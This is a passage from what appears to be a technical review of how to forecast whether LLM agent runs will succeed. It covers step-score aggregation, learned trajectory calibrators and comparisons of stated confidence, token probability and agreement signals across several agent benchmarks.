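Multiplying calibrated step scores can give a miscalibrated forecast for the run, as Lin and colleagues show with a simple example. An agent has to complete two steps, and a single toss of a fair coin decides whether both succeed or both fail. A forecast of 1/2 for each step is perfectly calibrated, but the product is 1/4, while the run succeeds half the time.

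When one fair coin flip decides both steps of a run, each step succeeds half the time. The run also succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but it never succeeds if the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. In both cases the step forecasts are 50% and their product is 25%, so no calculation that uses only these forecasts can give the right answer for both.

What is missing is the correlation between the steps. With *p₁* and *p₂* for the steps' success rates and *ρ* for the correlation between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is:

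P(*Y₁* = 1 and *Y₂* = 1) = *p₁p₂* + *ρ* × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) × √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

In the coin example, this is 1/4 + *ρ*/4, which gives 1/2 for a correlation of 1 and 0 for a correlation of −1. The error can become much larger over many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 0.35. But if one factor decided the outcome of all ten, such as whether the agent understood the request, the run would succeed 90% of the time.

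There is an exact formula that also multiplies one number per step:

P(every step succeeds) = *q₁* × *q₂* × … × *q_T*

Here *qₜ* is the chance that step *t* succeeds given that every earlier step did. In the coin example, *q₁* is 1/2, while *q₂* is 1 when both steps need heads and 0 when they need opposite results. Multiplying step probabilities is correct only if they are conditional in this way. A step score can be calibrated over all runs but miscalibrated for runs with no failure so far.

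Lin and colleagues also derive how far the two can differ. *R* is the chance that all steps before step *k* succeeded, and *ρₖ* is the correlation between that event and success at step *k*:

*qₖ* − *pₖ* = *ρₖ* × √(*pₖ*(1 − *pₖ*)) × √((1 − *R*) / *R*)

The last factor grows as error-free runs become rarer. Suppose step *k* succeeds 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.1. Then *qₖ* is 0.91 when 90% of runs have had no failure so far, and 0.96 when only 20% have. Adding up the differences between *qₖ* and the overall success rate at each step gives a limit on the product's total error, but even weak correlations can make that limit useless. In a typical 20-step case, correlations of about 0.13 push it above 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

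On ALFWorld, where the researchers could label every step, both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step when they had succeeded at earlier ones. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' average success rates gave a lower figure than the actual share of error-free runs. The researchers found much weaker evidence of this link between steps on chained questions, with a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions.

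Multiplying an agent's confidence scores for each step can also give a wrong forecast because the scores are wrong. Positive correlation between steps makes the product of the true step success rates lower than the run's actual success rate. If the product of the agent's scores is much too high, positive correlation can't explain the error, and the operator should check whether the scores are overconfident.

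### When the agent can recover

Even the exact formula gives only the probability of a run with no failed step, which equals the probability of task success only if no failure can be repaired. Suppose an agent must fetch the right order. It does so on the first attempt 60% of the time, always notices a wrong order, and gets the right one on its second attempt 90% of the time. The probability of an error-free run is 0.60, but the probability of success is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90, or 0.96.

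To avoid this problem, Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as successful if the agent could still complete the task afterwards. Fetching the wrong order would then be a success, since the agent can fetch another, while sending a refund to the wrong person might not be. Under this definition, a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, and the coin example no longer works. But nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, so estimating a step's label is as hard as forecasting the run.

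The conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate. If each step has a 5% chance of failing when no earlier step has failed, only about 130 of 1,000 runs will have had no failure after 40 steps, which leaves few runs for estimating the later probabilities. With enough labelled runs, fitting a forecast directly to task success, without step labels, may therefore be better.

### Weighting and propagating doubt

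Two methods from 2025 model how uncertainty passes from step to step instead of applying a fixed rule. SAUP, by Qiwei Zhao and colleagues, weights some steps more than others, so Oh and colleagues group it with the weighted averages. The choice of weights can change the average considerably. In the four-step example, a weight of 0.7 on the second step and 0.1 on each of the others would lower it from 0.79 to 0.555. A good weighting method would have to identify the doubtful step as the one that mattered, for instance because it decided which item the customer returned. UProp, by Jinhao Duan and colleagues, models how doubt about one decision carries over into later ones.

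Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe propagation in its simplest form. With *cₜ* for the confidence in step *t*, and *Vₜ* for the event that the run contains no critical error up to that step, the estimate is:

P(*Vₜ*) = *cₜ* × P(*Vₜ₋₁*)

For the four-step example, this gives 0.90, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.31. This estimate can never rise, so it stays low even if the agent uses the third step to find and correct its mistake. The researchers mention a cautious alternative, the lowest confidence so far, but it can't rise either.

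One method uses stated confidence mainly to improve the agent's decisions. At every step, the agent writes a confidence and a short explanation of its doubts next to its action, and both remain in its input for later steps. If the confidence is below a threshold, 0.85 by default, the agent reconsiders before it acts. It generates three alternatives, revises each up to three times, adds up the confidences for each distinct action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Two proposals to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.90, would total 1.70 and beat one proposal to go to the cabinet at 0.95.

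### Last, mean and minimum on ALFWorld and WebShop

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with six other versions of the agent on 140 ALFWorld and 140 WebShop tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per run. A plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting succeeded on 63.6% of the ALFWorld tasks and 29.3% of the WebShop tasks, while the full method succeeded on 74.3% and 42.9%. They then computed a forecast for each run with three aggregation rules. The table gives the AUROC first and the ECE second.

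| Agent | Last step | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain agent | 0.913 / 0.306 | 0.783 / 0.286 | 0.667 / 0.255 |
| ALFWorld, full method | 0.968 / 0.174 | 0.905 / 0.162 | 0.791 / 0.093 |
| WebShop, plain agent | 0.863 / 0.335 | 0.758 / 0.342 | 0.608 / 0.329 |
| WebShop, full method | 0.888 / 0.188 | 0.782 / 0.215 | 0.755 / 0.210 |

The last step's score ranked runs best, followed by the mean and then the minimum. This order was the same for all seven agents on both benchmarks, but the agents all worked on the same tasks, so their results are not fully independent. The minimum often had a lower ECE than the last step's score. Overconfidence in the agents could explain this, because taking the minimum tends to lower the forecast.

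Part of the last step's advantage probably comes from how runs end. An ALFWorld run ends when the agent reaches its goal, but a failing agent may continue to the 50-step limit. The last score of a successful run is therefore for the action that completed the task, while the last score of a failed run is often for an action taken while the agent was still searching. This difference makes successful and failed runs easy to tell apart, and the last step's advantage may be smaller on benchmarks where every run ends with a submitted answer. The difference is also of little use to an operator who wants to stop a failing run early.

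The reconsidering step can also make confidence less reliable. It usually raised the agent's confidence, often by more in runs that failed. Successful runs tended to start with high confidence, which left little room for an increase. In some hopeless cases, reconsidering made the agent more confident in a bad plan.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

An operator can learn a rule from finished runs instead of choosing one in advance. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), three members of the same team, do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which turns the token probabilities from a complete run into a single forecast.

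For each step, HTC averages the probability of the most likely token at every position, and does the same for the top few tokens. It also measures how unevenly confidence is distributed over the tokens of the step. It then summarises these values over the run in 48 numbers, called features, of four kinds:

- Nineteen describe change, such as the average and the largest change in confidence between steps.
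- Fourteen describe the first and last steps.
- Ten describe stability, such as how much the scores within a step vary.
- Five describe length, including the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

If the four scores in the example were average token probabilities, the features would include an average change of +0.017, a largest fall of 0.50, a first score of 0.90 and a last score of 0.95. The mean score does not show the sharp fall after the first step, but HTC can learn how much weight to give that fall.

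HTC turns the features into a probability with the logistic curve described earlier for the InterCode runs, but replaces *az* + *b* with a weighted sum of all the features, *w₁x₁* + … + *w₄₈x₄₈* + *b*. Training fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled runs. Each benchmark provides at most 500 runs, so 48 weights could easily fit chance patterns in the data. To prevent this, training adds a penalty for large weights. One version of HTC penalises the sum of their squares, which keeps all 48 features but shrinks their influence. The other penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. On average, this reduced version kept between 5 and 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

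Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks with agents that write Python code and can search the web. Most tasks were short-answer questions, from factual queries to graduate-level science. GAIA, with 165 tasks that often involve several tools and many steps, was closest to the work of a general assistant. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, graded the answers and agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases the experts checked.

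The table compares the reduced version with simpler forecasts on three of the benchmarks, again with AUROC first and ECE second. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains questions that are hard even for experts. The two probability columns include temperature scaling, a correction learned from labelled runs that moves all forecasts towards or away from 50%.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Last-step probability | Whole-run probability | HTC, reduced |
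|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.655 / 0.121 | 0.698 / 0.071 | 0.691 / 0.077 | 0.752 / 0.068 |
| GPQA | 0.593 / 0.454 | 0.610 / 0.139 | 0.643 / 0.136 | 0.706 / 0.102 |
| HLE | 0.614 / 0.656 | 0.628 / 0.436 | 0.570 / 0.433 | 0.644 / 0.031 |

HTC's large advantage in ECE on HLE is weak evidence that its features are useful. The error figures imply that agents succeeded on only about 10% of these questions. Temperature scaling can't move a forecast from above 50% to below it, but HTC has a constant that can lower every forecast to about 10%. Forecasting 10% for every question would also give HTC's Brier score of 0.090. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and by that measure HTC beat the best alternative by about 0.02 on HLE and 0.05 to 0.06 on the other two. Across all eight benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.82.

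On SimpleQA, HTC also had a lower average error than more complex learned models and varied less between training samples, which supports using a simple model for small data sets. The researchers did not compare it with SAUP or UProp because neither had an open-source implementation.

HTC relies partly on run length. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, the five length features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Step length also affects a feature they call attention entropy, which measures how evenly confidence is spread over the tokens of a step. If all *n* tokens have equal confidence, its value is ln *n*, so longer steps get higher values even if the model is no less certain. The pooled AUROCs are probably too high, because features that distinguish an easy benchmark from a hard one can raise them without distinguishing successful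 runs from failed ones within either benchmark.

### How far a learned rule transfers

A calibrator trained on one benchmark is much more useful if it also works on others, because every new set of labelled runs costs money. Zhang and colleagues trained the reduced version on one set of runs and applied it unchanged to another. The table compares this transferred calibrator with one trained on the target benchmark, with AUROC first and ECE second.

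| Trained on | Applied to | Transferred | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.732 / 0.070 | 0.729 / 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.629 / 0.304 | 0.706 / 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.689 / 0.028 | 0.665 / 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.792 / 0.081 | 0.816 / 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.645 / 0.504 | 0.644 / 0.031 |
| Seven benchmarks pooled | GAIA | 0.647 / 0.118 | 0.686 / 0.142 |

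A calibrator trained on either of the two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and HotpotQA, worked as well on the other set as one trained there. The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as HLE's own calibrator did, but its probabilities were about 50 percentage points off. This is probably because the weights determine the ranking, while the constant *b* reflects how often agents succeeded in the training runs. A calibrator trained on HLE and applied to the much easier MATH500 had an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.75. A modest number of labelled runs from the new setting would probably correct most of this error.

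Ranking did not always transfer either. For agents built on GPT-4.1, the AUROC of transferred calibrators ranged from 0.50, when trained on GPQA and applied to StrategyQA, to 0.80, when trained on HotpotQA and applied to MATH500.

The calibrator trained on seven benchmarks, none of them GAIA, had the lowest ECE on GAIA. A calibrator trained on GAIA ranked the runs better and had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). Forecasting 50% for every run would score 0.25, only slightly worse than either, so neither calibrator gives an operator much information about which GAIA runs to trust.

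## How the signals compare once a run has finished

A signal's AUROC also depends on the tasks and the model, so a fair comparison has to score several signals on the same runs. Four studies from 2026 do this for finished runs. In web research, the agent's stated confidence is clearly the best single signal. In customer service, no signal is reliable, and some do worse than a count of the agent's steps.

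### Web research

Li and colleagues (August 2026) ran the largest of these comparisons. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese version and 157 from HLE. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run. Each model attempted every question eight times, for about 26,000 runs in total. Another language model compared the final answers with the reference answers.

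The agents stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers also recorded perplexity, entropy, the least likely token and the most uncertain token. For each signal, they tried six ways to combine its values across steps and reported the one that did best in the most cases. The best rule was to take the last step for stated confidence and perplexity, and the highest value in the run for the other signals. The table gives the AUROC for each model, averaged over the three benchmarks.

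| Model | Final stated confidence | Perplexity | Entropy | Most uncertain token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues found that final stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 for GLM-4.7 on HLE to 0.92 for Qwen3.5-27B on BrowseComp. It beat every token-based signal in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The token-based signals also varied more between models. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, perplexity did about as well as guessing on HLE and on the Chinese questions, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55.

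A different aggregation rule would have changed the winner in only one combination, Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp. There, the signal from the most uncertain token, averaged over the last three steps, had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for final stated confidence. But averaging stated confidence over all steps, instead of taking the last value, lowers its mean AUROC from 0.84 to 0.71.

The agents' stated confidence was far too high at the end of a run, averaging 65% when only 31% of the runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.34, equal to the gap between these two figures, so no bin of runs was underconfident on average. An operator can still use stated confidence with a suitable threshold. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, 88% of the runs with a final confidence below 90% had failed, and these runs accounted for 76% of all failures. Lowering the threshold to 80% raised the share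 that had failed to 95% but caught only 46% of all failures. For comparison, the average failure rate in this threshold analysis was 62%. This and the 31% success rate don't add up to 100% because the success rate comes from a separate calibration analysis.

For two of the models, Li and colleagues also computed ten measures of agreement between the eight runs of each question, including semantic entropy, which they calculated from counts of the final answers. On BrowseComp, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for both models, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 for stated confidence. It also did worse than stated confidence on the Chinese questions. On HLE it did better, with 0.78 against 0.76 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 0.82 against 0.74 for GLM-4.7, possibly because HLE asks expert-level questions whose answers are hard to look up. An agent may be unable to tell that its answer to such a question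 is wrong, while repeated attempts may still produce different wrong answers.

Agreement is at a disadvantage here because, as in Mehta's experiment, all runs of a question share one score. Weighting the groups by the token probabilities of their answers, instead of counting answers, lowered the AUROC on HLE to 0.69 and 0.54.

### Token probability in customer service and function calls

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (August 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and 278 from τ²-bench (114 retail, 114 telecom and 50 airline). Each model attempted every task once at temperature 0, where it always writes the most likely token, and the aim was to forecast whether this run would succeed. The paper used three more runs at temperature 0.7 only to measure agreement. It reports separate AUROCs for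 each of the 20 combinations of five models and four task sets.

The token-based scores use only the tokens in the action span. The researchers computed sequence probability, length-normalised probability and entropy for each action, then summarised each run by the first-step value, last-step value, mean or minimum. Across 20 combinations, these 12 scores produced 240 AUROCs, and 91 were below 0.5.

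Most of the 91 scores below 0.5 are compatible with guessing. Only 21 have a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. Of those 21, 15 are on telecom tasks, and 11 come from combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. If all 240 scores came from guessing, about six intervals would still fall entirely below 0.5 by chance, so some of the backward rankings are probably real.

Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks shows most clearly how much the aggregation rule matters. The mean sequence probability of its actions had an AUROC of 0.725, the highest of any of these token-based scores on τ²-bench, while the sequence probability of its first action had an AUROC of 0.228. The two scores differ only in the aggregation rule, and the interval around the higher AUROC extends only about 0.15 in either direction.

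Sequence probability depends heavily on length, which may explain the high value. Suppose a tool call has ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, and a message to the customer has 60 tokens with a probability of 0.97 each. The call's sequence probability is 0.90 and the message's is 0.16. A run with as many calls as messages then has a mean of 0.53, and a run with three messages for every call has a mean of 0.35, although the token probabilities for each kind of step are the same in both runs. Qwen3.5-9B made tool calls in 37% of its steps in successful telecom runs and in 28% of its steps in failed ones. The mean may therefore have been higher in successful runs because more of their steps were tool calls. Length-normalised probability, averaged the same way, had an AUROC of only 0.34.

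The low value for the first action has a different cause. The first action is usually a message, and at that point the agent has seen only the customer's request. Any relation between the probability of that message and the outcome must therefore come mainly from the type of request.

Weighting the steps did not help either. The researchers tried adaptations of SAUP, for instance giving more weight to steps where the agent had drifted from the request, and the best averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench. They could not reproduce the original method because it needs separate records of the agent's thoughts, so these results do not show how well SAUP itself works.

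### Asking the agent about its own run

The researchers also gave each model the record of its own run, up to its last action, along with the rules and tools it had worked with. The model gave either a one-word verdict, from which the researchers took P(True), or a verdict with a stated probability.

On BFCL, P(True) worked well for every model, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. On τ²-bench it ranged from useful to misleading, with an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks but only 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B on airline tasks. A model's skill at the task does not explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, yet their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66.

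Some of these self-assessments were underconfident. MiniMax-M3's P(True) on airline tasks had an ECE of 0.56. The share of runs that failed was 0.26, and overconfidence can contribute at most that much to the ECE, so more than half of the error came from probabilities that were too low.

The prompt may have contributed to this. It listed skipped confirmations as failures, along with wrong arguments and partial completion, but the benchmark's checks on the final database do not detect a missing confirmation. A model that correctly detected one would lower its forecast for a run that the benchmark counts as a success. Some of the retail outcomes also depended on a language model's judgement, because GPT-4.1 helped to decide whether the agent had succeeded in 40 of the 114 tasks.

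### Agreement between the first run and three others

The researchers measured agreement by comparing the run at temperature 0 with each of the three extra runs. One of their simplest measures compares which kinds of action each run used. If one run of the refund agent looks up the customer, fetches the order, files the return and sends messages, and another does everything except file the return, they share three of four kinds of action, so their agreement is 0.75. The measure ignores arguments, so returns of two different bottles count as full agreement. Another measure, described earlier, has a language model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome.

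Judged agreement was the best signal for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.43 for the model's stated confidence. For all five models, the best agreement measure beat the best self-assessment on airline tasks, but the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

The method's weakness is that failed runs can also agree. Across τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% of pairs where both failed, and 22% of pairs with one success and one failure. These figures allow a rough estimate of when agreement starts to rank runs backwards. If each comparison run succeeds with probability *p*, the expected agreement is:

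For a successful run: 0.95*p* + 0.22(1 − *p*)

For a failed run: 0.22*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)

The expected agreement is the same for successful and failed runs when *p* is about 0.20. Below that, a successful run is compared mostly with failures that differ from it, while a failed run is compared with failures that sometimes match it. For GPT-4o-mini's telecom runs, 11% of which succeeded, the expected agreement is 0.30 for successful runs and 0.38 for failed ones, which fits the AUROC of 0.34 mentioned earlier. The estimate assumes that *p* is the same for every task. In practice, successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks, so agreement can still rank runs correctly at lower success rates.

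The agreement measures also reflect variation in the simulated customer's behaviour, because the customer starts afresh in each run. To isolate the agent, the researchers stopped GPT-4o-mini's airline runs at each of 647 decision points and sampled the next action five times without carrying it out. Agreement between these actions and the original ones had an AUROC of at most 0.59. This test is weak because only 12 runs succeeded, but it suggests that much of the information comes from what happens after an action.

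The agents wrote their actions as text, which does not seem to have distorted the results for agreement. On retail tasks, GPT-4o-mini's judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.761 with the provider's own tool interface and 0.759 with text actions.

### Why the family averages mislead

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* reports an average AUROC of 0.628 for token-based scores, 0.691 for self-assessment and 0.705 for agreement on actions. An operator should not expect these values in practice, because each average uses the best score in the family for each of the 20 combinations, which the researchers could identify only after they knew the outcomes. They had 12 token-based scores to choose from, two for self-assessment and four for agreement on actions.

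Picking the best of 12 scores raises the average even if none of them is informative. The AUROCs typically have a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of 12 uninformative scores with independent errors would average about 0.58. The real scores overlap considerably, which makes the advantage smaller but not negligible. On τ²-bench, choosing the best aggregation of token probabilities separately for each combination gives an average of 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the best single rule used throughout.

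The next table therefore keeps each score fixed across the 15 combinations on τ²-bench. It also includes the number of steps in the run, treating fewer steps as a sign of success.

| Score | Extra runs or model calls | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the last action | None | 0.53 |
| P(True) | One call | 0.59 |
| Agreement on kinds of action | Three runs | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | None | 0.66 |
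| Agreement on the outcome, judged by a model | Three runs and three calls | 0.68 |

Counting steps takes no extra computation, requires no access to the model's probabilities, and did better on average than P(True) or any token-based score. Only judged agreement did better, by a margin too small to be sure of. The step count was not reliable everywhere. It scored 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B on telecom tasks, where failed runs averaged 24 steps and successful ones 14, but 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks. A confidence signal that is no better than the step count may still improve the forecast when combined with it, but the study did not test combinations of the two.

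### Two smaller comparisons on τ²-bench

The small test by Oh and colleagues mentioned earlier used stronger models and averaged each signal over the run. The table lists the individual results.

| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
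| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

All three signals had a statistically significant correlation with success only in GPT-4.1's telecom runs, where stated confidence performed best. The apparent advantage of entropy for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom tasks means little because there were probably only four failures (the success rate corresponds to 110 out of 114 tasks). Moving one failed run from the lowest score to the highest would change the AUROC by 0.25.

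*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a small test of Qwen3.5-27B. It reports AUROCs of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks for sequence probability, and 0.485 and 0.523 for stated confidence. The paper describes all four as close to random guessing, but 0.205 is far from 0.5, so sequence probability separated successful airline runs from failed ones well, in one direction or the other. If higher probability was meant to indicate success, the failed runs tended to have higher probabilities. If it was meant to indicate failure, the successful runs did, and sequence probability predicted success with an AUROC of 0.795.

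The paper's random baseline had AUROCs of 0.441 and 0.472, which suggests a small sample. In the paper's main experiment, sequence probability for the same model had an AUROC of 0.547 on τ²-bench. The small test is therefore not good evidence that token probability is useless or misleading. The stated-confidence values are easier to interpret because they are near 0.5 in either direction.

The main experiment tests a method called RUPA, which links each step of a run to earlier steps that it repeats, continues or reacts to. The uncertainty of step *t* is:

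*Rₜ* = *λ_u* × *Uₜ* + *λ_h* × *Hₜ*

*Uₜ* is the step's own uncertainty, and *Hₜ* is the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps, with more weight on closely linked and recent ones. The constants *λ_u* and *λ_h* set how much each counts. *Uₜ* is entropy for the agent's own text, but for replies from the environment it reflects visible problems such as a failed call or an empty result.

On τ²-bench, the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA, RUPA's average AUROC was 0.656 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.645 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.780 for Gemma4-26B. Entropy alone scored 0.559, 0.579 and 0.711, and sequence probability was within 0.02 of entropy for all three models. The best competing method, which also used the run's history, was only 0.016 to 0.048 behind RUPA. Some of RUPA's advantage over entropy may come from detecting failed calls and repeated actions, which an operator could also count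 directly. The main comparison leaves out stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether RUPA predicts success better than asking the agent how confident it is.

### Why the studies disagree

The table below compares the results, averaged over the models in each row. The first three rows cover research benchmarks and come from Li and colleagues. The next four cover GPT-4o-mini and four open models and come from *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. In these seven rows, token probability is the length-normalised probability of the last step, and entropy is that of the most uncertain step. The last two rows cover GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 and come from Oh and colleagues, who averaged every signal over the run. The agent's own judgement is its final stated confidence in the first three rows, P(True) in the next four and its average stated confidence in the last two.

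| Benchmark and agents | Token probability | Entropy | Agent's own judgement | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, five large open models | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 (two models) |
| BrowseComp in Chinese, five large open models | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 (two models) |
| HLE, five large open models | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 (two models) |
| BFCL, GPT-4o-mini and four open models | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
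| τ² airline, GPT-4o-mini and four open models | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| τ² telecom, GPT-4o-mini and four open models | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| τ² retail, GPT-4o-mini and four open models | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| τ² telecom, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| τ² retail, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | Not tested |

The biggest difference is in how well agents judge their own work, and this seems to be mainly due to the kind of task. A BrowseComp question lists several conditions that the answer must meet, so an agent can check a candidate answer against each of them. A customer-service agent sees only what its tools return, but to succeed it must leave the database in a state that matches the customer's hidden instructions and the company's rules. It can misread a rule and see nothing in the record that contradicts its reading.

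Two comparisons support this explanation. With the same prompt, the same five models had an average P(True) of 0.79 on BFCL and 0.44 on airline tasks, so differences in models or wording can't explain the gap. Qwen3.5-27B's stated confidence was close to guessing in the small τ²-bench test by Ma, Cao and colleagues, but had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in web research. This second comparison is weaker because the two studies may have asked for confidence differently.

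How well final stated confidence separates successes from failures probably depends mainly on whether the agent can see the result of its work, not on whether its actions change anything. Li and colleagues also tested three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents create files and alter programs, and can check their work by opening the files or running the programs. Final stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87, about as high as in web research.

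The studies also differ in when the model gave its confidence. In web research, the agent gave its final confidence as part of the run. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, the model reviewed a record that stopped at its last action, before any reply from the customer. Oh and colleagues averaged confidence over the run. The same averaging lowered AUROC by 0.13 in Li and colleagues' study. If the agents in the two studies are similar, averaging could explain part of the low values for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5.

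The last step's token probability had an AUROC of 0.77 on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and about 0.5 on all three kinds of customer-service task. The difference may come from what the last step contains. In web research it contains the answer, so uncertainty about the answer can show up in the token probabilities. A customer-service run often ends with a polite closing message, several steps after an action such as a refund has gone through.

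Finally, small samples make some of the disagreements look larger than they are. Li and colleagues had 1,600 BrowseComp runs per model, although the eight runs of each question are not independent. The airline tasks provide only 50 runs per model. In eight of the 20 combinations in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, there were fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures, and the AUROC typically had a margin of error of 0.17. The margin was still 0.10 when outcomes were more balanced, so one combination is not enough to show that a signal scoring 0.71 is better than one scoring 0.66.

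### Cost and access

Token probability, entropy and P(True) all need probabilities that the providers of many closed models don't release, while stated confidence, agreement between runs and the step count work with any model.

Stated confidence takes almost no extra compute if the agent writes it during the run. A separate review takes only one extra call, but the model has to reread the whole record, which can be long. The review also comes too late to stop the agent from issuing a refund, unless the operator holds back the agent's actions until the review is finished.

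Nearly all the cost of measuring agreement comes from the repeated runs. The judge that compares them in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* cost $0.002 per task, and comparing kinds of action needs no model. Using fewer runs saves money but weakens the signal. On τ²-bench, judged agreement had an average AUROC of 0.68 with three extra runs and 0.63 with one. Even with eight runs per question, Li and colleagues found final stated confidence better than agreement on two of their three benchmarks, so stated confidence, which is also cheaper, is usually the better choice for web research.

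## How early in a run the signals become informative

An agent's final confidence comes too late to save the operator the cost of the run or to stop any refund the agent issued along the way. In the software repairs described above, models revised their forecasts after every tool call, but the forecasts mostly did not improve as the work went on. In web research, the forecasts improved sharply, but only at the very end of the run.

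### Cutting finished runs short

Researchers can measure how early a signal becomes informative by hiding the later steps of finished runs and forecasting the outcome from the rest. Li and colleagues did this for their web-research agents at every 10% of a run, from 0% to 100%, using only runs with at least 11 steps. At each point, they computed each signal's AUROC separately for the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, then averaged the results.

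As in the robot trials described earlier, an operator can't apply this truncation test to a live run because the run's final length is still unknown. At step 10, a run that will take 20 steps may look the same as one that will take 80.

Comparing runs at the same fraction of their length can also change the result. Lin and colleagues had an agent forecast its success at every step on HotpotQA questions. Its average forecast was 17 percentage points below the success rate at step 1, but above the success rate in the first quarter of a run's length. Most runs had exactly three steps, so they had no step in the first quarter. The first-quarter comparison therefore included only longer runs, which failed more often.

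A run's length also helps predict its outcome. On the same questions, a forecast that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.562, which rose to 0.645 when Lin and colleagues added the run's final length. In a truncation test, a signal that simply drifts with the step number may therefore look more informative than it is, because long runs are always at later steps than short ones.

### Weak signals until the last step

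Despite this possible advantage, no signal in Li and colleagues' test had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 90% of the way through. Stated confidence was the best signal throughout, but reached 0.85 only at completion. Kimi K2.6 had the most informative early confidence of the five models, with an AUROC of 0.67 at the halfway point.

Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the mean AUROC halfway through a run from 0.60 to 0.62. Three classifiers were also trained on stated confidence and four token-based signals together, but none did better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

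An alarm based on these signals would be nearly useless. Halfway through, flagging every run with a confidence below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. With a threshold of 80%, 68% of the flagged runs failed, and the alarm missed more than a third of the failures. Average confidence at this point was 77%, while 31% of runs succeeded. (As before, the two success rates come from separate analyses.)

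The wording of the question may explain part of the weakness of stated confidence. The main prompt asked how likely the current step was to retrieve relevant information, which is a forecast about the step rather than the run. Two other prompts, tried with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, asked for the probability that continuing along the current path would lead to the right answer, and they produced the same pattern. But an agent that expects to abandon its current path should give a low probability even if it expects to succeed in the end. None of the three prompts asked for the target that Hathidara proposes, the chance of eventual success given everything so far. However, token probability and entropy were also weak, and they do not depend on the question.

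### Changes of direction

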